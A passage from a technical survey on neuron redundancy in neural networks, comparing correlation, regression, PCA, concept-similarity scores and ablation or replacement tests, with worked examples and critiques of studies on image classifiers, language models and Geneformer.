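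Removing several neurons together can also have a different effect from removing each one alone. In the last row, removing both neurons gives an output of 0, which is much closer to the original 6 than the 153 or −147 that result from removing only one. Removing both can also change the output more than removing one. If two copies each have an outgoing weight of 1, the output is again 6, and it falls to 3 without one of them and to 0 without both. If the network's answer depends only on whether the output is above 2, pruning either neuron alone leaves the answer unchanged, but pruning both changes it.

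Activation redundancy doesn't make two neurons interchangeable. If a neuron's activation is always the sum of a dog neuron's and a cat neuron's, it is redundant because those two determine its value, but neither can replace it alone. The pictures that activate it most strongly might show a dog and a cat together, in which case it may not share a description with either neuron.

Concept redundancy doesn't guarantee activation redundancy, because a concept description covers so few inputs. NeuroCartography keeps 200 pictures for each neuron, about 0.02 per cent of ImageNet. Two neurons could have the same 200 pictures and still behave differently on nearly all the others.

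One component may also be able to stand in for another on some inputs but not on others. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, studied this for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the input. They switched off one head at a time and measured how well another head, once rescaled, could make up for it. Heads with similar weights, attention patterns or outputs were no better substitutes than dissimilar ones, and the correlations between similarity and substitutability were within 0.02 of zero.

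For a given attention head, the substitute that was most often the best of five candidates was best on only 31 per cent of 32 inputs. The figure would be about 29 per cent if the best substitute were random on each input. But when the researchers slightly changed a picture's colours, the best substitute stayed the same in 83 per cent of cases, so the variation between inputs wasn't just noise. These numbers may not carry over from attention heads to neurons, but they are a reason to be wary of treating interchangeability as a fixed property of a pair, or inferring it from similarity.

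### Same concept, different job

SemanticLens scores the redundancy of a set of neurons by measuring how similar each neuron's concept vector is to the closest other vector in the set, then averaging the results. Dreyer and colleagues warn that the semantic redundancy this score measures might not imply functional redundancy, and they use the example of a zebra and a boarfish to show why.

The classifier may use one stripe neuron as evidence for a zebra and the other as evidence for a boarfish. If a single stripe neuron replaced both, either animal would activate it, so it would not help to tell them apart. The redundancy score could therefore be high for two neurons even when the classifier needs the difference between them.

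A neuron's role also includes its effect on the rest of the network. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) distinguishes how the input determines a neuron's activation from how that activation affects the network's output. An ideal explanation would cover both, but a concept based on the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly covers only the first.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tested descriptions of features in language models, where a feature can be a single neuron or a direction across many. It tested them by steering, which means changing a feature's activation and observing what the model does. Descriptions based on the inputs that activate a feature failed to capture its effect on the output. Descriptions based on the words that a feature makes more likely did better, and combining the two kinds gave the best results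 overall.

Two neurons can respond to the same concept and have opposite effects. In a transformer, each layer reads from a running vector called the residual stream and adds its output to it. A neuron activates when the stream contains a certain direction, and then adds a direction of its own. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compares these two directions. If they match, the neuron strengthens the concept it detects, and the paper calls it an enrichment neuron. A depletion neuron adds the opposite of the direction it detects, which weakens the concept.

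For example, one neuron might detect that the model is about to predict the word "review" and make that prediction stronger, while another detects the same thing and makes it weaker. The same texts could activate both strongly, so a method that compares those texts might group the two neurons under "review".

In all 12 language models that Gerstner and Schütze studied, enrichment was more common in the early and middle layers, while later layers tended towards depletion. They classified neurons by their weights and didn't match them by concept, so their results don't show how often a concept group would mix enrichment and depletion neurons. A neuron's activation in these models can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the same neuron may add its output direction on some inputs and subtract it on others.

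One neuron in a group can also matter a great deal on its own. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a cluster of neurons labelled "say a capital", which is active when a language model is given a city, such as Dallas, and has to name the capital of its state, Austin. Multiplying the activation of one neuron in the cluster by factors between 0 and 2 could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most examples. This would be surprising if the other neurons could take over its role. But the researchers chose the neuron with the highest estimated influence, so the others may be more dispensable.

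### What each use of a group requires

In a map for navigating a network, the neurons in a group need only share a concept. A user who wants to know where a classifier handles dogs benefits from seeing a hundred dog neurons in one place, even if they all differ. Polysemantic neurons are a problem for such a map when each neuron can appear only once. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their tool can't split the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars, so a user who finds it among the cat neurons won't learn that it also responds to cars.

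A map that draws arrows between groups of neurons assumes more than one that only shows the groups. An arrow from "dog face" to "dog head" suggests that the neurons in the first group affect the second in similar ways. This is a version of the assumption that neurons in a group do the same job, and it fails if some of them excite the later group and others inhibit it.

A group's name can cover everything its members respond to only if each neuron responds to one concept and all the members share it. NeurFlow requires less, because it names only what the members' concepts have in common. A name such as "dog face" still describes only what activates the neurons, so using it to explain the group's effect on a prediction also requires evidence of that effect.

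Removing a group of neurons removes a concept only if the group includes every neuron the network could use for that concept. Redundancy makes it harder to include every such neuron. If the network has five copies of a neuron and the group contains four, the fifth may keep the concept available. The group's members should also do little else, since removing them removes their other functions too. They don't have to be copies of one another, or even do the same job. Removing a depletion neuron, which suppresses a concept, could make the concept stronger.

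Keeping one neuron to represent the whole group is the most demanding use, because it requires the neurons to be interchangeable. Even removing an exact copy requires changing a weight. In *Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Srinivas and Babu show that two neurons with the same incoming weights and bias can be replaced by one whose outgoing weight is the sum of theirs. For the copies with weights 51 and −49, the remaining neuron gets a weight of 2, and the output is 6 again.

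Neurons that are merely similar make much poorer substitutes. Duggal and colleagues tested their method on a network for handwritten digits, reducing its two hidden layers from 500 and 300 neurons to 100 and 60. Keeping one neuron per cluster cut accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, while keeping the same number of neurons at random cut it by 57.0 points. Part of the 13.3-point loss may be due to rewiring, since the pruning step simply drops the other neurons in each cluster.

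After retraining, the clustered network had lost no accuracy, and the randomly pruned one had lost only 0.18 points. Because a random selection recovered almost as well, accuracy after retraining is poor evidence that the neurons in a group were interchangeable to begin with.

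## Measuring overlap between neurons without changing the network

Pruning and retraining alter a network, so they give only indirect evidence of how much its neurons overlapped beforehand. Researchers can measure overlap more directly by running inputs through the trained network and comparing either the neurons' activations or the concepts they respond to. The two comparisons can give different results, because comparing activations uses every input, while comparing concepts usually uses only the few inputs that activate each neuron most strongly.

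### Correlation, regression and principal components

The simplest measure is the Pearson correlation between two neurons' activations over many inputs. It is 1 if one activation is always a fixed positive multiple of the other plus a constant, −1 if that multiple is negative, and 0 if the two have no linear relation. A neuron that is always ten times as active as another therefore correlates perfectly with it. Ignoring scale in this way suits a measure of redundancy, because the next layer's weights can compensate for a constant factor.

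Correlation only detects overlap between two neurons at a time. Regression can detect overlap among many, because it predicts each neuron's activation as a weighted sum of all the others in its layer. R², the usual measure of fit, is the share of the neuron's variance that the prediction explains. If R² is 1, the neuron has activation redundancy in the exact sense.

Principal component analysis (PCA) analyzes the whole layer at once. Each input corresponds to a point in a space with one axis per neuron. PCA finds the direction in which these points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. If the activations of 100 neurons vary in only 60 directions, 40 of the neurons are linear combinations of the other 60.

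In real networks almost every direction has a little variance, so researchers need a cutoff or a weighted count. Bi and colleagues use a weighted count called the effective rank,

exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ),

where λᵢ is the share of the total variance in direction i. If the variance is spread equally over k directions, the effective rank is k. They define spectral redundancy as 1 minus the effective rank divided by the number of neurons.

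The earlier example of a neuron that adds up a dog neuron and a cat neuron shows how the three measures differ. Suppose a layer has only these three neurons, and the network sees equal numbers of dog, cat and car pictures:

| Picture | Dog neuron | Cat neuron | Pet neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dog and cat neurons have a correlation of −0.5, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with the pet neuron. Each correlation explains only a quarter of the variance, so no two neurons look like copies. But the pet neuron is the sum of the other two, so regression on them predicts it perfectly. PCA finds equal variance in two directions and none in the third, which gives an effective rank of 2 and a spectral redundancy of one third.

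Regression also predicts the dog neuron perfectly, as pet minus cat, and the cat neuron as pet minus dog. All three neurons therefore count as redundant, but only one is superfluous, because once one is removed, neither of the remaining two can be computed from the other. PCA gives the right number of superfluous neurons but doesn't identify which to remove.

A concept grouping would probably miss this redundancy, because it compares neurons in pairs and the redundancy is a relation among three. Pairwise correlations get weaker when the redundancy involves more neurons. For example, a neuron that is the sum of 25 unrelated neurons with equal variance has a correlation of only 0.2 with each of them.

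### Random subsets that can replace a layer

Trained networks show redundancy that involves many neurons at once. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, picked random subsets of the last hidden layer of wide image classifiers and used regression to predict the whole layer's activations from each subset. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, about 100 random neurons out of 512 were enough to predict the whole layer almost perfectly. With the rest switched off and no retraining, the network still classified nearly all the training images correctly. The number of neurons needed was about 200 of 1,024 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and about 50 of 512 for telling odd from even handwritten digits.

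Above the threshold, the small errors in the predictions were almost uncorrelated between neurons. The gap between the test error of a subset of w neurons and that of a large ensemble of networks shrank in proportion to 1/√w, the same rate at which averaging independent measurements reduces error. Doimo and colleagues therefore call a subset above the threshold a "clone" of the layer.

A clone is a set of perhaps 100 neurons that carries the same information as another such set. The neurons in a clone can all be different, and none needs a counterpart in another clone, so Bi and colleagues' summary of the result as groups of nearly identical neurons is easy to misread. In the example above, any two of the three neurons determine the third, so every pair carries the information of the whole layer although no two neurons are alike. The experiments are therefore strong evidence of activation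 redundancy but provide little evidence about whether individual neurons share a concept.

Clones appeared only in networks that fitted their training data perfectly and were trained with a penalty on large weights. ImageNet classifiers didn't meet the first condition. Doimo and colleagues widened a ResNet50 to give its last hidden layer 8,192 neurons, four times the standard number, but it still misclassified about 8 per cent of its training images. A random half of that layer's neurons could not reconstruct all the relevant variation in the other half. Most concept-grouping methods have been demonstrated on ImageNet classifiers, so their users can't assume this kind of redundancy.

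In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023), Nanda, Speicher and colleagues applied a looser test to 30 pretrained vision models. They trained a linear classifier for a new task on a random subset of neurons from the last hidden layer, and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the full layer. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a classifier using 20 per cent of the layer's neurons came within 5 per cent of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of neurons they could discard at random while keeping 90 per cent of the full layer's accuracy.

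| Model | Neurons in layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

The redundant share of the same ResNet50 layer ranges from 90 per cent for the ten broad classes of CIFAR-10 to 20 per cent for 102 kinds of flower. Telling two flowers apart may require neurons that are not needed to tell ships from frogs. So a figure for a layer's redundancy means little without the task and the permitted loss of accuracy.

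These results are compatible with the absence of clones in ImageNet classifiers, because Nanda and colleagues allowed some loss of accuracy and trained a new classifier for each subset, while Doimo and colleagues wanted the subset to reproduce everything the layer represents. As Nanda and colleagues discarded neurons, accuracy fell mainly on a few classes, which an average over all classes hides. Removing neurons from a "dog" group might therefore barely change average accuracy but make the network worse at recognizing one breed.

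Nanda and colleagues also found that a random subset of more than about 20 per cent of a layer's neurons worked about as well as the same number of top principal components, which are the directions that capture the most variance. Training a ResNet50 with a penalty on correlations between neurons hardly changed how many neurons they could discard. One would expect this if the redundancy lies mostly in combinations of neurons, but they tried only one penalty strength, which may have been too weak.

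### Choosing neurons by mapping entropy

If random subsets work well, carefully chosen ones might work better. Mele and colleagues choose neurons using only the statistics of their activations, without labels or gradients. They reduce each activation to its sign, so that every input produces a pattern of pluses and minuses across the layer, and count how often each pattern occurs. Discarding a neuron merges the patterns that differ only in that neuron. The method divides the merged probability equally among the original patterns and compares the result with the true frequencies:

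S = Σ p ln(p / p̄),

where p is the true frequency of a pattern and p̄ is its frequency after the equal division. This sum is the mapping entropy, and the best subset of a given size is the one that minimizes it.

For example, if a pattern that occurs on 50 per cent of inputs merges with one that occurs on 10 per cent, each is assigned 30 per cent, and the merger adds about 0.15 to the total. Merging two equally common patterns adds nothing, even if the network's answer depends on the difference between them.

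The method can be tested on the student networks whose hidden neurons are copies of a smaller teacher's. When the copies were exact, the best subset contained one neuron for each teacher neuron, or 2 of the 10 neurons in a small network and 5 of the 25 in a larger one. Training the small network produced slightly inexact copies, whose weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.999 to those of their teacher neurons. The smallest best subset that represented all teacher neurons equally then contained 4 of the 10 neurons in the small network and 15 of the 25 in the larger trained network.

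At that similarity, two copies of the same teacher neuron disagree in sign on only about 2 per cent of inputs. Mapping entropy counts these disagreements as information to preserve, whether or not they affect the output. It can therefore make a layer of near-copies look much less redundant than it is in practice.

Mele and colleagues also trained a network with 30 hidden neurons to tell smoother random signals from rougher ones. Half of the neurons developed weights concentrated on a short stretch of the signal, and the other half developed weights that alternated in sign across all of it. Either half alone could separate the two classes after the researchers adjusted the output threshold. Grouping the neurons by what they respond to would presumably keep the two halves apart and make both seem necessary to the computation, even though either is sufficient.

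On this task, subsets chosen by mapping entropy usually classified more accurately than random ones when 8 or 12 neurons were left, but differed little from them when 22 were left. The pattern was similar in a network that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, where the advantage was clearest with 3 to 12 of 30 neurons. All these layers are far smaller than those that concept-grouping methods analyze.

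### Redundancy in language models

Often quoted figures like "85 per cent of a language model's neurons are redundant" go back to Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), who studied two early models, BERT and XLNet, in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*. In BERT, they recorded 9,984 units over roughly 44,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and computed the correlation between every pair of units, about 50 million pairs. They defined the distance between two units as 1 minus the absolute value of their correlation, and grouped nearby units with hierarchical clustering. They then kept one random unit per cluster and trained new classifiers on those units for tasks such as labelling parts of speech.

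With a distance threshold of 0.7, this removed 85 per cent of the units in BERT and 92 per cent of those in XLNet without reducing average accuracy. But a distance of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.3, and two units with that correlation share 9 per cent of their variance. Most of the removed units were therefore far from being copies of the units kept to represent them. Accuracy probably held up because the 1,500 or so units left in BERT still contained enough information for these tasks. A random 1,500 units might have done about as well, as random subsets did in vision models.

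Some of the overlap also comes from the architecture. The units in this study are the 768 numbers in each layer's output. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, neighbouring layers' outputs are bound to resemble each other. Dalvi and colleagues found that at a stricter threshold of 0.3, about 95 per cent of clusters contained only units from the same layer or adjacent layers. They interpret this as redundancy among neighbouring layers, but this result doesn't show that the feed-forward neurons inside those layers duplicate each other.

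Computing requirements limit work on larger models, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of units. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 4,096 outputs each, which makes more than 8 billion pairs. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) tests whether storing weights at lower precision makes neurons more redundant in Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B. Computing requirements restricted that analysis to those two models and one set of yes-or-no questions.

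A smaller comparison is more directly relevant to groups of neurons that share a function. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) measured the effective dimensionality of neurons selective for rare tokens and divided it by the number of neurons, using random neurons as a control. The ratio would be close to 1 if the neurons varied independently and equally, and close to 0 if they were a large group of copies.

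| Model | Rare-token neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.90 |

In every model, neurons with a common function were more dependent on one another than random neurons were. They were still far from copies, since even at the lowest ratio a hundred of them would vary in about 72 dimensions. These models are small and old, but the newer *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) also suggests partial overlap. In that study, a group of six neurons linked to "an" before a vowel still worked after losing any one member, but not after losing several.

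### Scoring overlap between concepts

None of these measurements requires a description of any neuron. To measure concept redundancy, researchers compare the descriptions themselves. For m neurons, the SemanticLens redundancy score of Dreyer and colleagues is

(1/m) Σₖ maxⱼ≠ₖ s(k, j),

where s(k, j) is the cosine similarity between the concept vectors of neurons k and j. The score is the average similarity between each neuron and its nearest neighbour.

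Suppose neurons A and B have a similarity of 0.9, A and C have a similarity of 0.4, and B and C have a similarity of 0.3. A and B are each other's nearest neighbours, at 0.9, and C's nearest neighbour is A, at 0.4. The score is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.73. The similarity between B and C does not affect it.

The score considers only each neuron's nearest neighbour, so fifty identical pairs of neurons score 1, and so do a hundred copies of a single neuron, even though the first set represents fifty different concepts and the second only one. A high score therefore means that most neurons have at least one close neighbour. It doesn't show how many concepts the layer represents or what percentage of its neurons could be removed.

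The similarities match what people see. Dreyer and colleagues showed online participants three sets of ten pictures, two sets from one neuron and one from another, and asked them to find the odd one out. Participants chose correctly in 85.6 per cent of cases, while comparing the concept vectors gave the right answer in over 97 per cent. However, the researchers chose the two neurons in each trial at random, so most trials probably didn't involve the fine distinctions between similar neurons that matter within a group.

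### Why wider layers get higher scores

Dreyer and colleagues found more redundancy in larger and wider ImageNet classifiers, such as ResNet101, than in narrow ones, such as ResNet18. In a smaller experiment with 26 ImageNet classes, the redundancy score was 84.3 per cent for a ResNet34, which has 512 neurons in its last hidden layer, and 88.9 per cent for a ResNet50, which has 2,048.

The comparison favours this result, because a neuron in a wider layer has more chances of finding a near neighbour. Suppose that any two neurons have a probability q of a similarity above 0.8, regardless of the width of the layer, and that the pairs are independent. In a layer of m neurons, the probability that a given neuron has at least one neighbour this close is

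1 − (1 − q)ᵐ⁻¹.

If q is 0.001, the result is 40 per cent for 512 neurons and 87 per cent for 2,048. The wider layer would score much higher even though two neurons picked at random from it are no more alike. This effect alone could explain a gap of a few points between a ResNet34 and a ResNet50.

It is fairer to take many random samples of 512 neurons from the wider layer, score each, and average the results. This method would still detect extensive duplication. If the layer of 2,048 consisted of sets of four identical neurons, about 58 per cent of the neurons in a sample of 512 would have a copy in the same sample. The full-layer score remains useful for finding out whether each neuron in one particular network has a close neighbour somewhere in its layer.

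A count of correlated pairs can also rise just because a layer has more neurons. Sathish and Sheet (2019), in *Unit Impulse Response as an Explainer of Redundancy*, compared LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, with a version that had ten times as many parameters per layer. They fed each network an impulse, an input that is zero except at a single point, and correlated the responses of the neurons in each layer. The larger network had more pairs of highly correlated responses. But with ten times the parameters, its first layer has 60 neurons instead of 6, and 1,770 pairs instead of 15, so the count would rise even if the proportion of similar pairs stayed the same.

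### Coarse labels and short lists of examples

When researchers describe neurons with labels from a fixed list, the length of the list sets a minimum for the redundancy they find. If they label 2,048 neurons from a list of 1,000 terms, at least 1,048 neurons must repeat another neuron's label. With a list of 100 terms, the minimum rises to 1,948. These figures depend only on the numbers of neurons and terms, so they would be the same for an untrained network.

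A longer and finer list reduces these forced repeats but makes the labels less reliable. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on how far the measured match between a neuron and a concept can be from the true one. One common measure of the match, AUROC, is the probability that the neuron is more active on a random picture with the concept than on one without it. For n pictures, of which a fraction ρ contain the concept, the limit on the error is proportional to

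1/√(ρ(1 − ρ)n).

For the same guaranteed precision, a concept that appears in one picture in a thousand needs about 250 times as many pictures as one that appears in half of them. The number of pictures needed also grows slowly with the number of labels, because each extra label is another chance for a wrong label to fit well by accident. Fine-grained labels, such as individual dog breeds, are both rare and numerous. With too few pictures, two neurons with the same concept may get different labels, which hides redundancy, or two different neurons may get the same wrong label, which makes them look redundant.

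Yan and colleagues suggest repeating the labelling on many random resamples of the pictures to collect a set of plausible labels for each neuron. This could also show how uncertain estimates of concept redundancy are. If two neurons share a label in only half of the resamples, the evidence that they have the same concept is weak.

Short lists of examples can make similar neurons look different, as well as making different neurons look alike. If activations followed a normal distribution, two neurons with a correlation of 0.8 would share only about a fifth of the pictures in their top 0.02 per cent. NeuroCartography keeps 200 pictures for each neuron, which is about 0.02 per cent of ImageNet, so such a pair would have about 40 pictures in common. The tool's lenient first round would usually group them. A method that required most of the pictures to match would treat them as unrelated, even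 though each neuron's activations would explain 64 per cent of the variance in the other's.

A more informative check would compare neurons at several levels of activation, for example on random pictures from the top 1 per cent, the middle of the range and the bottom. If the neurons agreed only at the top, that would support giving them the same label but not calling them redundant.

### When concepts match but activations differ

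Graph neural networks take graphs as input, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as links, and each neuron has an activation for every node. In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) marked the nodes where a neuron's activation exceeded a threshold, then searched for the logical formula that best described those nodes. The formulas combine simple properties, such as being a certain type of atom or being next to one.

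In a network that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations, at least three neurons detected NO₂, a chemical group known to cause them. The formulas describing these neurons' concepts differed only slightly, so almost any concept measure would class the neurons as redundant. But Xuanyuan and colleagues note that neurons with similar concepts can have very different activation strengths. The formulas miss these differences because they only describe which nodes exceed the threshold.

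Whether the neurons' activations are also redundant depends on how their strengths differ. If one NO₂ neuron is always three times as active as another, their correlation is 1 and the next layer can adjust for the factor. But suppose a tenth of all atoms belong to NO₂ groups, and two neurons are inactive everywhere else. On half of the NO₂ atoms, the first neuron has an activation of 1 and the second has an activation of 3. On the other half, the values are reversed. Both neurons detect the same atoms, yet their correlation is only 0.57. The difference between their activations separates two kinds of NO₂ atom, a distinction that neither the label nor the formula captures. Xuanyuan and colleagues do not say which of these cases their neurons resemble.

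Such small differences can matter in another of their networks, which classifies graphs of film actors, linked by joint appearances, as belonging to action or romance films. One neuron responds to actors with at most seven links and another to actors with at most five. Their concepts are almost the same, but the first strongly indicates action and the second romance. Both neurons are active for actors with five links or fewer, where they favor opposite classes, but only the first is active for actors with six or seven. Merging them into a single "few links" group would hide a distinction that the classifier appears to rely on.

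## Testing overlap by removing and replacing neurons

To find out whether a network relies on the difference between two neurons, researchers have to change the neurons' activations and see what happens to the output. Measuring overlap isn't enough, because later layers may use a small difference between two almost perfectly correlated neurons and make no use of a large difference between two others.

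### Removing one neuron, a pair and the whole group

The usual intervention is ablation, which sets a neuron's activation to zero or to its average. A thorough test of a group has four steps:

1. Ablate each neuron alone and record how much the output changes.
2. Ablate each pair, and then the whole group.
3. Repeat this with matched random groups, which have the same size and come from the same layer.
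4. Undo the ablations, replace one neuron's activation with a rescaled copy of another's, and record the change again.

For a group of ten neurons, the first two steps take 56 passes over the test inputs: ten for the single neurons, 45 for the pairs and one for the whole group. The last step replaces activation a with a scaled activation c·b, which fits a most closely when c = Σab / Σb², with both sums taken over many inputs.

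The replacement step is needed because ablation can give very different results for the same pair of duplicates. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, which is 1 on the input being tested. A later unit combines them, and the damage is the drop in that unit's activation:

| The later unit takes their | Remove the first | Remove the second | Remove both | Joint damage is | Replace the first with the second |
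|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0 | 0 | 1 | More than additive | 0 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Additive | 0 |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 | 1 | Less than additive | 0 |

The two neurons, a and b, are exact duplicates in every row. When removed alone, either neuron looks useless if the output is their maximum and indispensable if it is their minimum. Of the tests that change a single neuron, only replacement gives the same answer for the mean, the maximum and the minimum. ReLU networks can compute all three functions: the mean is a weighted sum, the maximum is a + ReLU(b − a), and the minimum is a − ReLU(a − b).

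A neuron can also pass the replacement test when its replacement isn't a duplicate. If a neuron has no effect on the network's output, anything can replace it. In the maximum row, even an unrelated neuron could replace the first one, provided it was never more active than the second. A useful control is to replace every neuron in the group with a copy of one member, then with a copy of a random neuron from the same layer. If the members are duplicates, the first change has no effect in any row, while the second does damage in every row unless the random neuron happens to behave the same way.

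The replacement test also compares only the neurons' activations, not their effects on later layers. The two copies with outgoing weights of 51 and −49 would pass it, even though one raises the output and the other lowers it. Showing that the neurons in a group push a prediction in the same direction also requires comparing their outgoing weights.

### Backups in a language model

A well-studied case in GPT-2 small resembles the maximum row, though it involves attention heads, not neurons. The model has to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". Three heads do most of the copying of that name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that the model favours the right name over the wrong one by a margin of 2.57, and that removing all three heads reduces this by only 0.28, because eight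 backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

The backup heads are not copies of the main heads, because they do little while the main heads work and so have quite different activations in the intact model. When removing components together does more damage than the sum of removing each alone, this is evidence that they can compensate for each other's removal, but not that they are duplicates.

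Gong and colleagues find such backups by measuring the effect of removing each head, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads. They then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This method ranks a known backup above another head with a probability of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that uses only the intact model and 0.5 for chance. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement made on single components of the intact model.

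Single and pair ablations aren't enough to predict the effect of removing a larger group either. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a group's total effect is the sum of its members' individual effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more. A group of ten has 1,013 such terms, and testing all the pairs reveals only 45 of them. In the paper's experiment on the same name-completion task, replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with those from a different prompt reduced the margin by 3.68, less than replacing the outputs of just the 26 heads known to be involved. The damage from removing a group therefore doesn't measure how much of the task the group performs.

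One can also reverse the experiment by restoring a single component in a model that is processing a different input. In the example with two duplicates, restoring one neuron after removing both recovers 1 with the maximum, 0.5 with the mean and nothing with the minimum. In the maximum row, restoring therefore reveals the duplicate that single removal misses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the two procedures can rank heads very differently. On the name task, the rank correlation was 0.92 in GPT-2 small when the contrasting prompt swapped just the names, but 0.51 when the prompts differed more, and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Anyone who claims that a component is dispensable therefore needs to specify the intervention and the prompts.

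### What the Geneformer ratios measure

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, used pair and group ablation on Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells. The units were features from sparse autoencoders, added networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Kendiukhov chose eight triples of features with related biological labels, such as cell division or metabolism. He removed them singly, in pairs and all together in 200 cells, and measured how the features in the last layer changed. The ratio for a triple is

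R = |d(ABC)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|),

where d is the size of the effect on a last-layer feature. The ratio averaged 0.59 for triples from the same biological pathway, compared with 0.74 for pairs in earlier work. Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy deepens as more features are removed, and that it is a fundamental design principle of the model.

The three-row example suggests a different reading of the ratio. For a pair of duplicates, the ratio is 1 with the mean and 0.5 with the minimum. With the maximum, it is undefined because the single effects are zero, and it would be far above 1 if they were tiny instead. Kendiukhov classifies ratios above 1 as synergy, so backups that cover for one another would count as synergy, the opposite of redundancy. A low ratio means that removing one feature already does much of the damage, so the model can't easily do without any of the features.

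A chain of features would produce the same pattern. Every triple contains one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11. If the first drives the second and the second drives the third, removing any one of them breaks the chain, and removing all three does no further harm. The ratio would be 1/3 even though each feature does a different job. In most triples, removing the third feature added very little once the first two were gone. This fits a chain better than true backups, because with backups the last removal would do the most damage.

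An even simpler explanation may be that d is a standardized effect. Kendiukhov's companion paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), defines it as the average change in a feature's activation divided by a standard deviation. The method keeps a running mean and variance of the changes across cells, so the divisor is probably the standard deviation of those changes. If so, d isn't additive even when the underlying effects are.

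Suppose that removing either of two features lowers a later feature's activation by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so each has d = 1. Suppose also that the two effects vary independently between cells. If the effects simply add, removing both features lowers the activation by 2, with a standard deviation of √2. The joint d is then 2/√2, or 1.41, and its ratio to the sum of the separate d values is 0.71. For three such features the ratio is 0.58. The reported values, 0.74 and 0.59, are close to what features with no overlap would produce. If d was instead calculated using the standard deviation of the feature's activation, this explanation fails, but the ones based on the minimum and the chain still apply.

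The study has no random triples, which would have helped to separate these explanations. The nearest thing to a control is one triple that mixes DNA damage with cell division. Its ratio was 0.56, slightly lower than the average for triples from a single pathway, so sharing a pathway doesn't seem to be what makes the ratio low. In the companion paper, removing an early feature reduced the activation of later features in about 80 per cent of the strong links. Kendiukhov interprets this as a sign that the features carry necessary rather than redundant information. That interpretation fits the low ratios better than the idea that the features are spare copies.

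### Comparing groups with random groups

Removing a group of neurons may do a lot of damage simply because the group is large or lies in a sensitive layer. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) controlled for both by comparing each cluster of neurons with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They clustered neurons by the strength of their connections or by the correlation of their activations, either across the whole network or around one layer at a time. These clustering methods don't use concept descriptions, but the same comparison works for neurons grouped by concept.

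They tested two properties. A cluster is important if removing it reduces accuracy. It is coherent if its neurons are associated with the same features of the input, which they measured in three ways:

- Uneven damage: the difference between the class that suffers most and the class that suffers least when the cluster is removed.
- Joint activation: how strongly a single image, optimized for the purpose, can activate the whole cluster.
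- Confident output: how strongly the network favours particular classes when it sees that image.

They compared each cluster's score x with the average score μ of its random groups by calculating 2x/(x + μ). The result is 1 if x equals μ, and 1.5 if x is three times μ. The table gives the range of averages across the four clustering methods.

| Network, data | Loss of accuracy | Uneven damage | Joint activation |
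|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.88–1.12 | 0.65–0.70 | 1.00–1.03 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 0.81–1.08 | 0.53–0.64 | 0.93–1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.68–0.96 | 0.41–0.70 | 0.87–1.38 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.06–1.21 | 0.79–0.88 | 1.04–1.08 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.93–0.98 | 0.96–0.98 | Not reported |

VGG-16 was the only network in which removing a cluster consistently did more damage, on average, than removing random neurons. In the VGG trained on CIFAR-10 and in ResNet18, it did less. Yet in every network, when Hod and colleagues ranked each cluster among its random groups, they found more highly important clusters than chance would produce. Both results can be true if a few clusters matter a great deal and many others matter little. An explanation that uses a particular group therefore needs a test of that group, because an average over all groups doesn't show whether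 that one matters.

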